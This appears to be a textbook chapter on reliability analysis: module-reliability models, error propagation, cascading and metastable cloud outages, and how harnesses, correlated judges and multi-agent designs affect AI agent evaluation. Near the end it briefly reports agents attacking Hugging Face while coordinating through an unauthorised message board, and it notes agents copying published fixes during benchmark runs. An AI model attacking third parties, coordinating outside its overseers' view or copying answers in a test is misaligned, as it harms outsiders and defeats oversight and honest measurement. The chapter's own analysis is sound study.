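Cheung's formula also assumes that transfers between modules never fail. *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure* (Littlewood, 1979) had already included such failures. If one transfer in 1,000 fails, the program's reliability at q = 0.9 drops from 0.899 to 0.883, because a typical run has about twenty transfers.

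Wang and colleagues extended the method to modules that run at the same time and to modules that call others repeatedly, and applied it to an industrial real-time financial system. They report that the calculated reliability was close to the observed value. This is encouraging because the system combined several kinds of structure, but it is only one system, and a close overall estimate doesn't show that the parts of the model are right. An error that makes the estimate too low, such as treating similar records as independent, can cancel one that makes it too high.

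The structural model also needs a reliability estimate for each module. Suppose a program runs each of its three modules once and must fail less than once in 10,000 runs. If each module is allowed a third of that failure rate, showing with 99 per cent confidence that one module meets its limit takes about 138,000 failure-free tests, compared with 46,000 for testing the whole program. The model saves testing only if the modules are much quicker to test separately or have long records of use in other products. Such records apply only if the new product gives the module similar inputs, and Ariane 5 did not do so for the software it reused from Ariane 4.

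Structural models are more useful for comparing designs than for proving extreme reliability, since an error in a module's reliability figure will often affect both designs in a similar way. KIT's *Reliability Prediction for Component-based Software Architectures* describes a method that software architects can use to compare designs before all the components exist. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to proofs of extreme reliability is hard to answer. A Markov model normally includes only the transfers of control that the designer planned, so it leaves out unintended ones and anything missing from the specification.

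### Following an error through a design

In Cheung's model, a module either works or fails, and any failure makes the whole run fail. Real modules can fail in different ways, with different effects. A missing temperature reading may make a controller shut down safely, while a wrong but believable one may cause an accident. *Error-propagation models* therefore distinguish types of error, such as a missing, late or wrong value, and trace each type along the connections in the design.

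Suppose a thermometer sends readings to a controller, which opens a water valve when a vessel gets hot. If the controller receives no reading, it opens the valve as a precaution. Engineers describe each component separately, listing what can go wrong at its output and why:

| Component | Error at its output | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Reading too low | Thermometer drifts (10⁻³) |
| Thermometer | No reading | Wire breaks (10⁻³) |
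| Controller | No command to open the valve | Reading too low, or software fault (10⁻⁴) |
| Controller | Unnecessary command to open the valve | No reading |
| Valve | No water | No command to open, or valve sticks (10⁻⁴) |

A computer can now build the fault tree by starting at "no water" and following the causes backwards through the connections. The minimal cut sets are a drifting thermometer, a software fault and a sticking valve, with a total probability of 1.2 × 10⁻³. The broken wire doesn't appear because it causes too much water, not too little. An analyst with only a single failure probability for the thermometer, 2 × 10⁻³, would have estimated the risk at 2.2 × 10⁻³.

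If the designers add a second thermometer and make the controller use the higher reading, both must drift before the vessel goes without water. If they drift independently, the total drops to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The designers change the design and the controller's entry, and the computer rebuilds the tree. It can also build a tree for "unnecessary water", which would show that either thermometer reading too high is now enough to open the valve.

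HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies), which researchers at the University of York developed in the late 1990s, works this way. It also uses the same descriptions to produce FMEA tables, which list the system failures that each component failure can cause. Engineers call this general approach *model-based safety analysis* because they derive the analysis from a model of the design instead of creating it separately.

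The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), an SAE International standard for describing computer systems, has a supplement for the same purpose called the error model annex. It provides a standard set of error types and lets engineers describe how a component moves between states such as working, degraded and failed. Errors in the model can also pass from a processor to every program running on it. If the programs reading the two thermometers share a processor, the model can include that processor's failure as a common cause, which someone drawing the tree by hand might overlook.

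These methods are particularly helpful when different people know different parts of the system. If the engineers who knew about Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signals and those who knew about the stored record had each described their own component, a computer could have connected the two facts. But the first group considered the signals normal, so they might not have listed them as errors.

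The batch reactor is harder for these methods because there was no wrong message to trace. Engineers could add the danger to the model only after recognising it, as with a hand-drawn fault tree.

Automatic updating can also give false confidence. When programmers change how a module behaves, the computer will rebuild the fault tree from the old description unless someone revises that description. For example, a new version of the controller might keep using the last reading after the wire breaks, instead of opening the valve. A broken wire could then leave the vessel without water, but the rebuilt tree would still omit that cause.

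## How large software services fail as a whole

Cheung's model gives each module a fixed reliability, however busy it is. In an online service with thousands of servers, an overloaded server is more likely to fail, and each server's load depends on how many others are working. The servers' failures are therefore linked even if the servers have no fault in common.

A list of component failures leaves out two ways a large service can fail as a whole. In a *cascading failure*, work moves from a failed part to others and overloads them in turn. In a *metastable failure*, a brief disturbance starts a feedback loop that keeps the service down after the disturbance has ended.

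### How an overload spreads

Suppose ten servers share 850 requests a second, each can handle 100, and an overloaded server crashes. If one fails, the other nine receive about 94 requests each and the service keeps working. If two fail, the remaining eight receive about 106 each. When the first of these crashes, the load on the other seven rises to about 121 each, and they soon crash too.

If each of ten servers is independently out of order 1 per cent of the time, two or more are out together about 0.4 per cent of the time. An analyst could calculate that from the structure alone. But if losing two servers sets off a cascade, the other eight handle no requests, where the analyst might have expected them to handle 94 per cent.

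### How an outage outlasts its cause

Bronson, Charapko and colleagues described the second mechanism in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems. It can occur without any hardware failure, configuration error or software bug. They found that the root cause is often a feature that makes the system more efficient or reliable.

Retrying is one such feature. A program that gets no answer within a set time usually sends its request again. This helps if the first message was lost, but not if the server is too busy to reply.

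Take a database that can serve 300 requests a second and receives 280. The programs that use it wait one second for an answer and retry once. Something then stalls the database for ten seconds:

1. At least 2,800 requests pile up during the stall.
2. When the database resumes, it starts with the oldest requests, whose senders have stopped waiting.
3. New requests join the back of the queue and time out, so the programs send each one twice.
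4. Demand stays near 560 requests a second, and the queue grows by 260 a second.

The database now works at full speed, but every answer arrives too late to be useful. Without retries, its spare capacity of 20 requests a second would have cleared the backlog in 140 seconds.

The service can run normally at any load below 300, but once it is in the loop, it recovers only if the original demand falls below 150, because retries double that demand. Emptying the queue would also end the loop, which is why a restart often works.

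The loop depends on the database spending time on requests that nobody is waiting for. If it instead rejected every request it couldn't answer in time, and rejecting them took almost no work, 300 of the 560 requests would succeed, so fewer programs would retry. Demand would drop to 410, 355, 323 and 300 in successive rounds, and then return to 280.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a similar system, in which a server could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. A small surge disrupted the system only temporarily, but a larger one left a backlog that kept growing without limit after the surge ended. They call the underlying faults "sins of composition" because each part responds to a disturbance in a way that would stabilize that part if it were alone. Their simulation assumed unlimited retries and an unlimited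 queue, so it shows how the loop works but not how often real services enter it.

Operators could avoid the loop by keeping the database's load below 150, but they would need about twice as much hardware. Huang (2022) notes that operators choose to run in the vulnerable range because it is much more efficient. Brooker (2021) considers Bronson and colleagues' work important but thinks they overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew about such problems.

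### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, an outage lasting about fourteen and a half hours began in the Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud-computing provider. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. Several parts kept those addresses up to date:

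| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Planner | Produces plans that list which machines should receive traffic |
| Three Enactors, in separate zones | Apply the latest plan, even if a zone is lost |
| Check before applying a plan | Stops an old plan from replacing a newer one |
| Clean-up | Deletes plans much older than the one just applied |

Just before the outage, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked its plan at the start, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan and begun the clean-up. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

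Running three Enactors was a sensible protection against losing a zone, but it also made the accident possible, because a lone Enactor could not have fallen behind another. In STPA's terms, the slow Enactor acted on an outdated process model.

Engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., only 18 per cent of the way through the outage. The system that manages the physical servers keeps a temporary lease on each one, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. The system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after the original cause had gone. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they began to limit incoming work and restart machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 all the leases were back.

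The resulting backlog delayed network settings for new virtual machines. Automatic health checks then failed on healthy machines, so the system took working capacity out of service. Engineers fixed this at 9:36 by turning off the automatic removal.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, to test how the server manager recovers, and to restrict incoming work when queues grow. These last three changes would help even if the next outage began with a different fault.

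### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, many of those websites showed error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) describes how the trouble passed through four parts of its system:

1. Engineers changed the permissions on a database to control access more precisely. This also made a second set of tables visible.
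2. A query that listed the contents of the first set now returned entries from both. It produced a file of "features", the traits that a machine-learning model uses to tell automated visitors from people.
3. Cloudflare's distribution system sent the enlarged file to the whole network within minutes, as it did with every update, so that the model could keep up with new attacks.
4. The program that handles traffic had reserved memory for 200 features. The file exceeded that limit, and the program crashed.

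Cloudflare says the file doubled in size and that it normally used about 60 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the number of features must have more than doubled.

The permissions change, the fast updates and the memory limit were all reasonable, but crashing when the limit was exceeded was not. A sceptic could fairly call that crash a component failure. An FMEA row for "file too large" might have prevented the outage without any analysis of interactions.

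Extra servers did not help because they all received the same file, so β in the beta-factor model was close to 1. Differences between versions of the traffic program reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Some customers were still on an older version, which did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked automated visitors also blocked people.

Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because they were updating the database gradually, and the query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on. After they restored a good file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the customer control panel until engineers added capacity.

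Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, to add ways to switch features off across the network, and to stop error reports from using up computing resources. It also began reviewing how each module in the traffic program handles errors.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 is a clearer example of a cascade. It disrupted email and other office services for nearly 24 hours. Microsoft (2026) attributes it to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. Under heavy load, the defect made a server unresponsive.

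The load rose because maintenance had taken some servers out of service, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateway, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the gateway could normally have handled all three together. About 14 per cent of capacity was missing, so each remaining server had to carry roughly 16 per cent more, even without the Teams traffic.

As servers stopped responding, the system sent their users to other servers, which then became overloaded too. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, more than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies the figure only to North American servers. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but a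 separate problem stopped the barriers from working.

Recovery was slow because waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed each server that engineers brought back. Microsoft's redundancy harmed the service twice, first by spreading the load and then by concentrating it on the few servers that had recovered. The company plans to change how it distributes traffic and to divide the gateway into smaller zones, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

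### Load tests that go past capacity

An ordinary load test raises traffic to the expected peak and measures how well the service performs. The database in the retry example would pass such a test at 290 requests a second. To find the retry loop, testers have to overload the database, return the load to 280 requests a second and check whether the database recovers. They also need to vary the size and length of the overload, because the simulated server recovered from a small surge but not from a larger one.

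The test system has to resemble the real one. Microsoft's load tests missed its defect because they used different traffic and weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. AWS already tested its server manager at large scale but needed additional tests for recovery.

Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, propose using simulations and mathematical models of queues to predict when a service is vulnerable. Engineers can then explore thousands of combinations of load, timeout and retry policy with little effort, and run full tests only on the worrying ones. But a model won't show a feedback loop that its designer left out.

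### Causing faults on purpose

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cause a fault to see how a system responds. They might switch off a server, delay messages or cut one service off from another. Netflix popularised fault injection in live systems in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random. Engineers usually begin with a small share of real traffic and stop if customers notice.

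Tests on a running system use the real hardware, traffic and configuration, which a laboratory copy may lack. AWS could have discovered the collapse before the outage if it had cut its server manager off from DynamoDB for two hours on a large enough scale. Companies often describe such exercises but rarely publish comparisons of outages with and without them, so it is hard to say how much they reduce the risk of outages.

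This method can easily miss rare timing faults. If slowing an Enactor triggered the AWS accident once in 5,000 attempts, a thousand experiments would have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing it. Combinations of faults are also a problem, since 50 possible faults can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

Fault injection also can't find outages that begin without a fault to inject. Cloudflare's outage began with a permissions change that did what the engineers intended, and the three conditions that exposed Microsoft's defect were all routine. A safe experiment may be too small to start a cascade, because the rest of the service absorbs the extra load. Engineers can learn that the service survives losing 1 per cent of its servers without learning what happens when it loses 20 per cent.

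### Releasing changes in stages

In a *staged rollout*, engineers install a change on a few servers first, then extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This catches defects that show up quickly. But Microsoft's defect was in a fix that rolled out over several weeks from July 2026 and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

If the conditions that expose a defect occur at random about once in 90 days, a three-week rollout has only a 21 per cent chance of including them. Even then, the rollout stage under way may involve too few servers for the defect to matter. Microsoft's delay also made the change harder to undo, because its usual tools for reversing a recent release couldn't quickly remove code released months earlier.

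Engineers have to introduce a change's effects gradually, as well as install it gradually. Cloudflare updated its database gradually, but each bad file still went to the entire network. Speed also matters, especially for security. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* reports that Microsoft wants to install urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour, after an earlier fix took five or six days. That would give engineers little time to notice that a fix is harmful.

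### Limiting retries and the spread of a fault

A *retry budget* limits retries to a fixed share of requests. For the database, a budget of 10 per cent would still allow 308 requests a second, slightly more than it can serve. A budget of 5 per cent would limit demand to 294 requests a second, so the database could clear its backlog in about eight minutes.

Programs can also wait longer before each new attempt. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that this ended the loop in their simulation, but they preferred having the server handle original requests before retries, which avoids the extra delay. In the retry example, the database would serve all 280 original requests and use its remaining capacity for 20 retries.

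A *circuit breaker* stops all requests to a service when too many fail, for example more than 10 per cent. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* warns that circuit breakers make a system harder to test, because the system then behaves in two very different ways, and can slow recovery by blocking requests the service could have handled.

Engineers can limit the spread of a fault by dividing a service into separate *cells*, each with its own servers and customers. If one of twenty equal cells collapses, 5 per cent of customers lose the service. But each cell needs its own spare capacity. Twenty cells of ten servers need at least twenty spares for every cell to survive losing a server, whereas a single pool of 200 servers might need only about six. Microsoft's experience shows that engineers should also test the separation between cells by overloading one and checking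 that the others are unaffected.

Limits on automatic actions can reduce the damage from a mistaken instruction. In February 2026 a Cloudflare clean-up program treated an empty value as an order to remove everything. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the program withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, roughly a quarter of the total, before engineers intervened. A rule that paused the program after it had withdrawn 1 per cent of the blocks would have stopped it at about 44.

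Each of these safeguards adds a part that can cause problems. In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, Hochstein (2026) includes the complexity added by reliability systems among the risks he considers unavoidable. For example, AWS's planned limit on removing capacity will keep healthy machines in service when health checks wrongly mark them as faulty, but it may also prevent the removal of machines that the checks correctly identify as faulty.

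## What testing an AI model leaves out about the system around it

After the outages at AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft, engineers could say what each program should have done, but they often can't say that about an AI model. Nobody has written down the correct output for every input a large language model might receive. Developers publish rules and test scores for their models, but these cover a tiny part of what users will ask. If failure means departing from a specification, it is often unclear whether a model has failed.

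### A component that depends on its surroundings

Companies increasingly use language models as *agents*, which carry out multi-step tasks by running programs, searching files or sending messages. The software around the model is called its *harness*, or scaffold. It assembles the model's input at each step, runs the tools the model calls, stores notes, retries after errors and determines when to stop. The model keeps no memory between steps, so its only record of earlier work is what the harness includes in the next input.

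Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, express this dependence in a formula. If sₜ is the full state of the task at step t, the model's next action aₜ is a random draw from

π( · | c(sₜ))

π is the model, and c is the part of the state that the harness passes to it. The same model can therefore act differently at the same point in the same task if two harnesses pass it different parts of the state.

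A *model evaluation* measures how a model performs under fixed conditions, so that people can compare it with other models. A *system evaluation* measures how well the whole system, including the model's tools, permissions, monitors and human overseers, does its job in actual use. A model evaluation is like a manufacturer's bench test of a valve, which can't show whether the valve is safe on a particular pipe.

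Evaluating a model and evaluating the whole system can lead to opposite judgements of the same behaviour. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents real faults to repair from public software projects. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71 per cent of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network, because copying the answer doesn't show how well a model can program. But finding the published repair may be the right thing to do for a company that only wants the fault repaired.

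### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own features for managing context: it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses long conversations. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

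| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two harnesses are 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. Changing the reasoning setting shifts the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but hardly affects it in the other. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

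OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest entries. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old entries instead of deleting them raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output as before.

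OpenAI has an interest in this explanation. It also changed the limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), though it considers the two limits nearly equal for these games. But ARC Prize's own tests of Astra, on unpublished games, also support this explanation.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same simple conditions, and the other to measure a model with the features its developer designed for it, so neither gives the "true" score. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW had printed the same comparison itself. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points remain when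 both models use the same harness, and the other 37 come from changing the harness.

### How much the harness usually matters

Zhang and colleagues argue that in long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. They cite SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 9.5 points higher in a different harness, Claude Code. On a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of tasks in one harness and 34 per cent in another.

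Most of these figures come from other organisations' leaderboards, and few account for chance, although an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points. The test had 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks, while chance variation in a single run was about two.

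Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13 per cent of tasks, and rerunning them with the same harness changed about as many. No harness was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses.

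But some pairs of model and harness worked unusually well or badly together. *MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a way to separate such effects. It writes the score of model m in harness h on a particular run as

y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

where μ is the overall average, αₘ is the model's average effect, βₕ is the harness's average effect, γₘₕ is the effect of that particular pairing, and ε is the variation between reruns. The γ term is easiest to see in two of Liu and Han's models that respond to the harnesses in opposite ways. These are their average scores over two runs of the 45 hardest tasks:

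| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.6% | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.1% | 24.4% | 27.8% |
| Average | 38.3% | 42.2% | 40.3% |

OpenCode is better by about 4 points on average, but it is 14 points better for the first model and 7 points worse for the second, the Qwen model. The pairing effect γ is about 5 points in each direction, compared with 2 points for the harness's average effect β. A buyer who looked only at averages would pick the wrong harness for the Qwen model.

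Other comparisons also find that the model usually matters more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that, across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. This doesn't quite contradict Zhang and colleagues, who restrict their claim to models of similar ability. But their claim depends heavily on that restriction, because the model can't explain much of the variation when the models are nearly equal.

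The size of the effect also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across different harnesses, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranges from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, though this estimate is very uncertain, to 0.85 on a benchmark in which agents reproduce scientific results.

The evidence is consistent if a harness matters most when it withholds something the task requires. Liu and Han compared three mature products that each give a model roughly what it needs to repair software. ARC Prize's standard harness deliberately withholds the model's earlier reasoning in games where players have to learn from experience. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one harness scored 19 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73 per cent with a full one.

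For anyone deploying an agent, testing their own model and harness together is more useful than knowing the average effect of harnesses. The test has to be repeated often enough to separate a real difference from luck, which can take many tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

### Why errors accumulate in long tasks

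A long task that fails if any step fails is a series system. If each of its n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37 per cent of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a hopeful conclusion from the same formula. The number of steps an agent can complete with an even chance of success is

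n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. An improvement that looks trivial in a test of single steps can therefore make tasks ten times longer feasible.

A checker that finds and repairs mistakes has a similar effect, provided that it does not introduce many of its own:

| Checker | Error rate per step after checking | 100-step tasks that succeed |
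|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Leads to repair of half the errors | 0.5% | 61% |
| Leads to repair of 90% of errors | 0.1% | 90% |
| Leads to repair of 90% of errors, but spoils one correct step in 200 | 0.6% | 55% |

All these figures assume that each step has the same chance of error, regardless of the task and of what happened earlier. For real agents, the chance is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than assumed.

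Errors may be concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 10 per cent of the steps in one task out of ten, and none in the others. Its average accuracy is 99 per cent per step, but it completes 90 per cent of its 100-step tasks, compared with 37 per cent if the errors were spread randomly across all tasks.

Accuracy can also decline as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn for the model to look up and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of being error-free after 15 turns. If an agent's error rate rises steadily from 1 to 3 per cent over 100 steps,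 only 13 per cent of its tasks succeed, so a tester who measured only the early steps would greatly overestimate its success rate.

Part of the decline came from the conversation getting longer. To find out whether the models' own mistakes also contributed, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors those answers contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

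This effect doesn't change the 37 per cent in the simple calculation, which treats the task as failed after the first mistake. It matters for systems that try to recover from mistakes. If a checker reports an error but the harness leaves the faulty attempt in the conversation, the next step may be more likely to go wrong. Removing the faulty attempt might help more than adding a second checker.

### Checkers and judges that make the same mistakes

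The share of errors a checker catches also depends on which errors it has to find. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the errors that testers plant but only half of those the agent makes, because both models find the same things difficult. The success rate over 100 steps is then 61 per cent, instead of the 90 per cent expected from the test with planted errors. This is the same problem of common-cause failure that affects pumps.

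*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In results from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In results from 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

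Random choice is a low bar for comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably also agree more than a third of the time. That doesn't explain the differences between pairs of models as easily. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. Using a better model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

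Shared errors distort tests in which one model acts as a judge of another. Suppose a judge can answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. When it and another model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time:

| Out of 100 questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is correct | 70 | 96 |
| Model and judge are both correct | 68 | 88 |
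| Model and judge are both wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 5 | 1 |
| Score from the judge | 73 | 89 |

The judge marks the weaker model's wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes, and it marks the stronger model's correct answers as wrong when only that model gets the question right. Together these errors shrink a real difference of 26 points to 16. Kim and colleagues found both errors in their data, and judges especially overrated weaker models from their own company.

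Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and calculated that the ten were worth about as much as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same result. With n judges and a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

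n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges, this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. The figure can't exceed 1/ρ, which is less than five, however many judges a company adds. In up to 28 per cent of the researchers' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the calculation left out the shared errors.

The correlation matters even more when a system relies on two judges to stop a dangerous action. If each judge misses 10 per cent of such actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.21, 2.9 per cent of the actions get past both judges, compared with 1 per cent if the judges were independent.

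Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised "decision models", which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds tended to make mistakes on the same cases, and passing uncertain cases from one to the other brought only small gains. Some of these errors may stem from the human grading, since the graders sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

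Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted answers, then using the results to choose a voting method. This costs more than adding an eleventh model, but testers would learn little from another model about the mistakes that all the judges share.

### What goes wrong among several agents

Some systems divide the work among several agents. One may plan a program, another write it and a third test it. Even if all three use the same model, they can misinterpret one another's output or each rely on another to check the result.

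Cemri and colleagues published the best-known classification of these problems in 2025, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). In this work, "failure" means that the whole system did not complete its task. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes MAST as covering 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven software frameworks. It has 14 types of failure in three groups, for which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples:

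| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | Ambiguous tasks, unclear roles, missing constraints |
| Misalignment between agents | Poor communication, conflicting goals, different versions of the current state |
| Checking the result | Inadequate or missing checks |

Three people independently labelled 15 of the traces and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model then labelled the full set, so the totals depend on an AI judge.

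Cemri and colleagues also redesigned ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company, but kept the same model. Clearer roles raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25 to 34.4 per cent. A new structure, in which the agents repeated their work until a review approved it, raised the rate to 40.6 per cent. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so luck could account for much of the gain. The redesigned system also still failed most of its tasks.

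The groups also do not show what would solve each problem. If an agent ignores its assigned role, MAST classifies this as a system design problem, but a model that follows instructions better might remove it without any redesign.

Later researchers had more trouble agreeing on causes. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) uses four categories derived from MAST. Its three annotators all picked the same point in the run as the source of the trouble 74 per cent of the time, but their agreement on the main category was only 0.62 by Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for three or more people. This disagreement matters because the category determines the repair. An engineer who blames an unclear instruction will change a different part of the system from one who blames a missing check.

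Diagnosing failures automatically is no easier. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested three automatic methods on records from 127 systems and found it very difficult to identify the responsible agent. One reason, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), is that unsuccessful runs often finish normally, with no error message. *MAESTRO* also found that AI judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when they were judging the same answer.

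*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a larger classification, which sorts 3,211 unsuccessful runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific types. On average, a random sample of 50 runs contained all the broad and narrower categories and about 21 of the 26 types, but finding nearly all the types took 2,000 runs. An engineer who studies only a small sample may therefore miss rare types, such as agents agreeing too readily or agents misreading a tool's output.

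Rare failures can be dangerous, and a sample of 50 runs will probably miss a type of failure that occurs in one run in 1,000. No sample can reveal a type that hasn't occurred, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that engineers can't use MAST to predict which problems a new design will have. It also cites research in which a single agent with the same tools and information often did as well as several, at much lower cost. Removing agents can therefore be a good redesign, since it also removes the connections between them.

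Agents may also have connections that nobody designed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were communicating through an unauthorised shared message board, although people had assumed they were isolated from one another. Tests of a single agent could not have revealed this communication.

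### What better models fix

Much of this evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced, and better models remove some of the problems. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, training a model to reason before answering stopped its earlier mistakes from causing new ones, while making it larger did not. Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four additions without writing out its reasoning, but the reasoning version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. If the chance of error was the same at each addition, GPT-5 made roughly one mistake per 3,000 additions.

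A better model can also partly make up for a poor harness. In the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, where a model keeps only its own notes, the best score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise. Astra invented a shorthand for the position of objects, the rules of each game and its own unfinished plans. Still, Astra scored 37 points higher in the other harness, so good notes did not fully replace the reasoning that the standard harness discarded.

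*Harness-Bench* (2026) gives some evidence that this pattern is general. In one of its tests, models with higher average scores tended to have scores that varied less between harnesses, with a correlation of −0.57. But the test included only seven models, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance almost one time in five. Scores near the maximum also have less room to vary.

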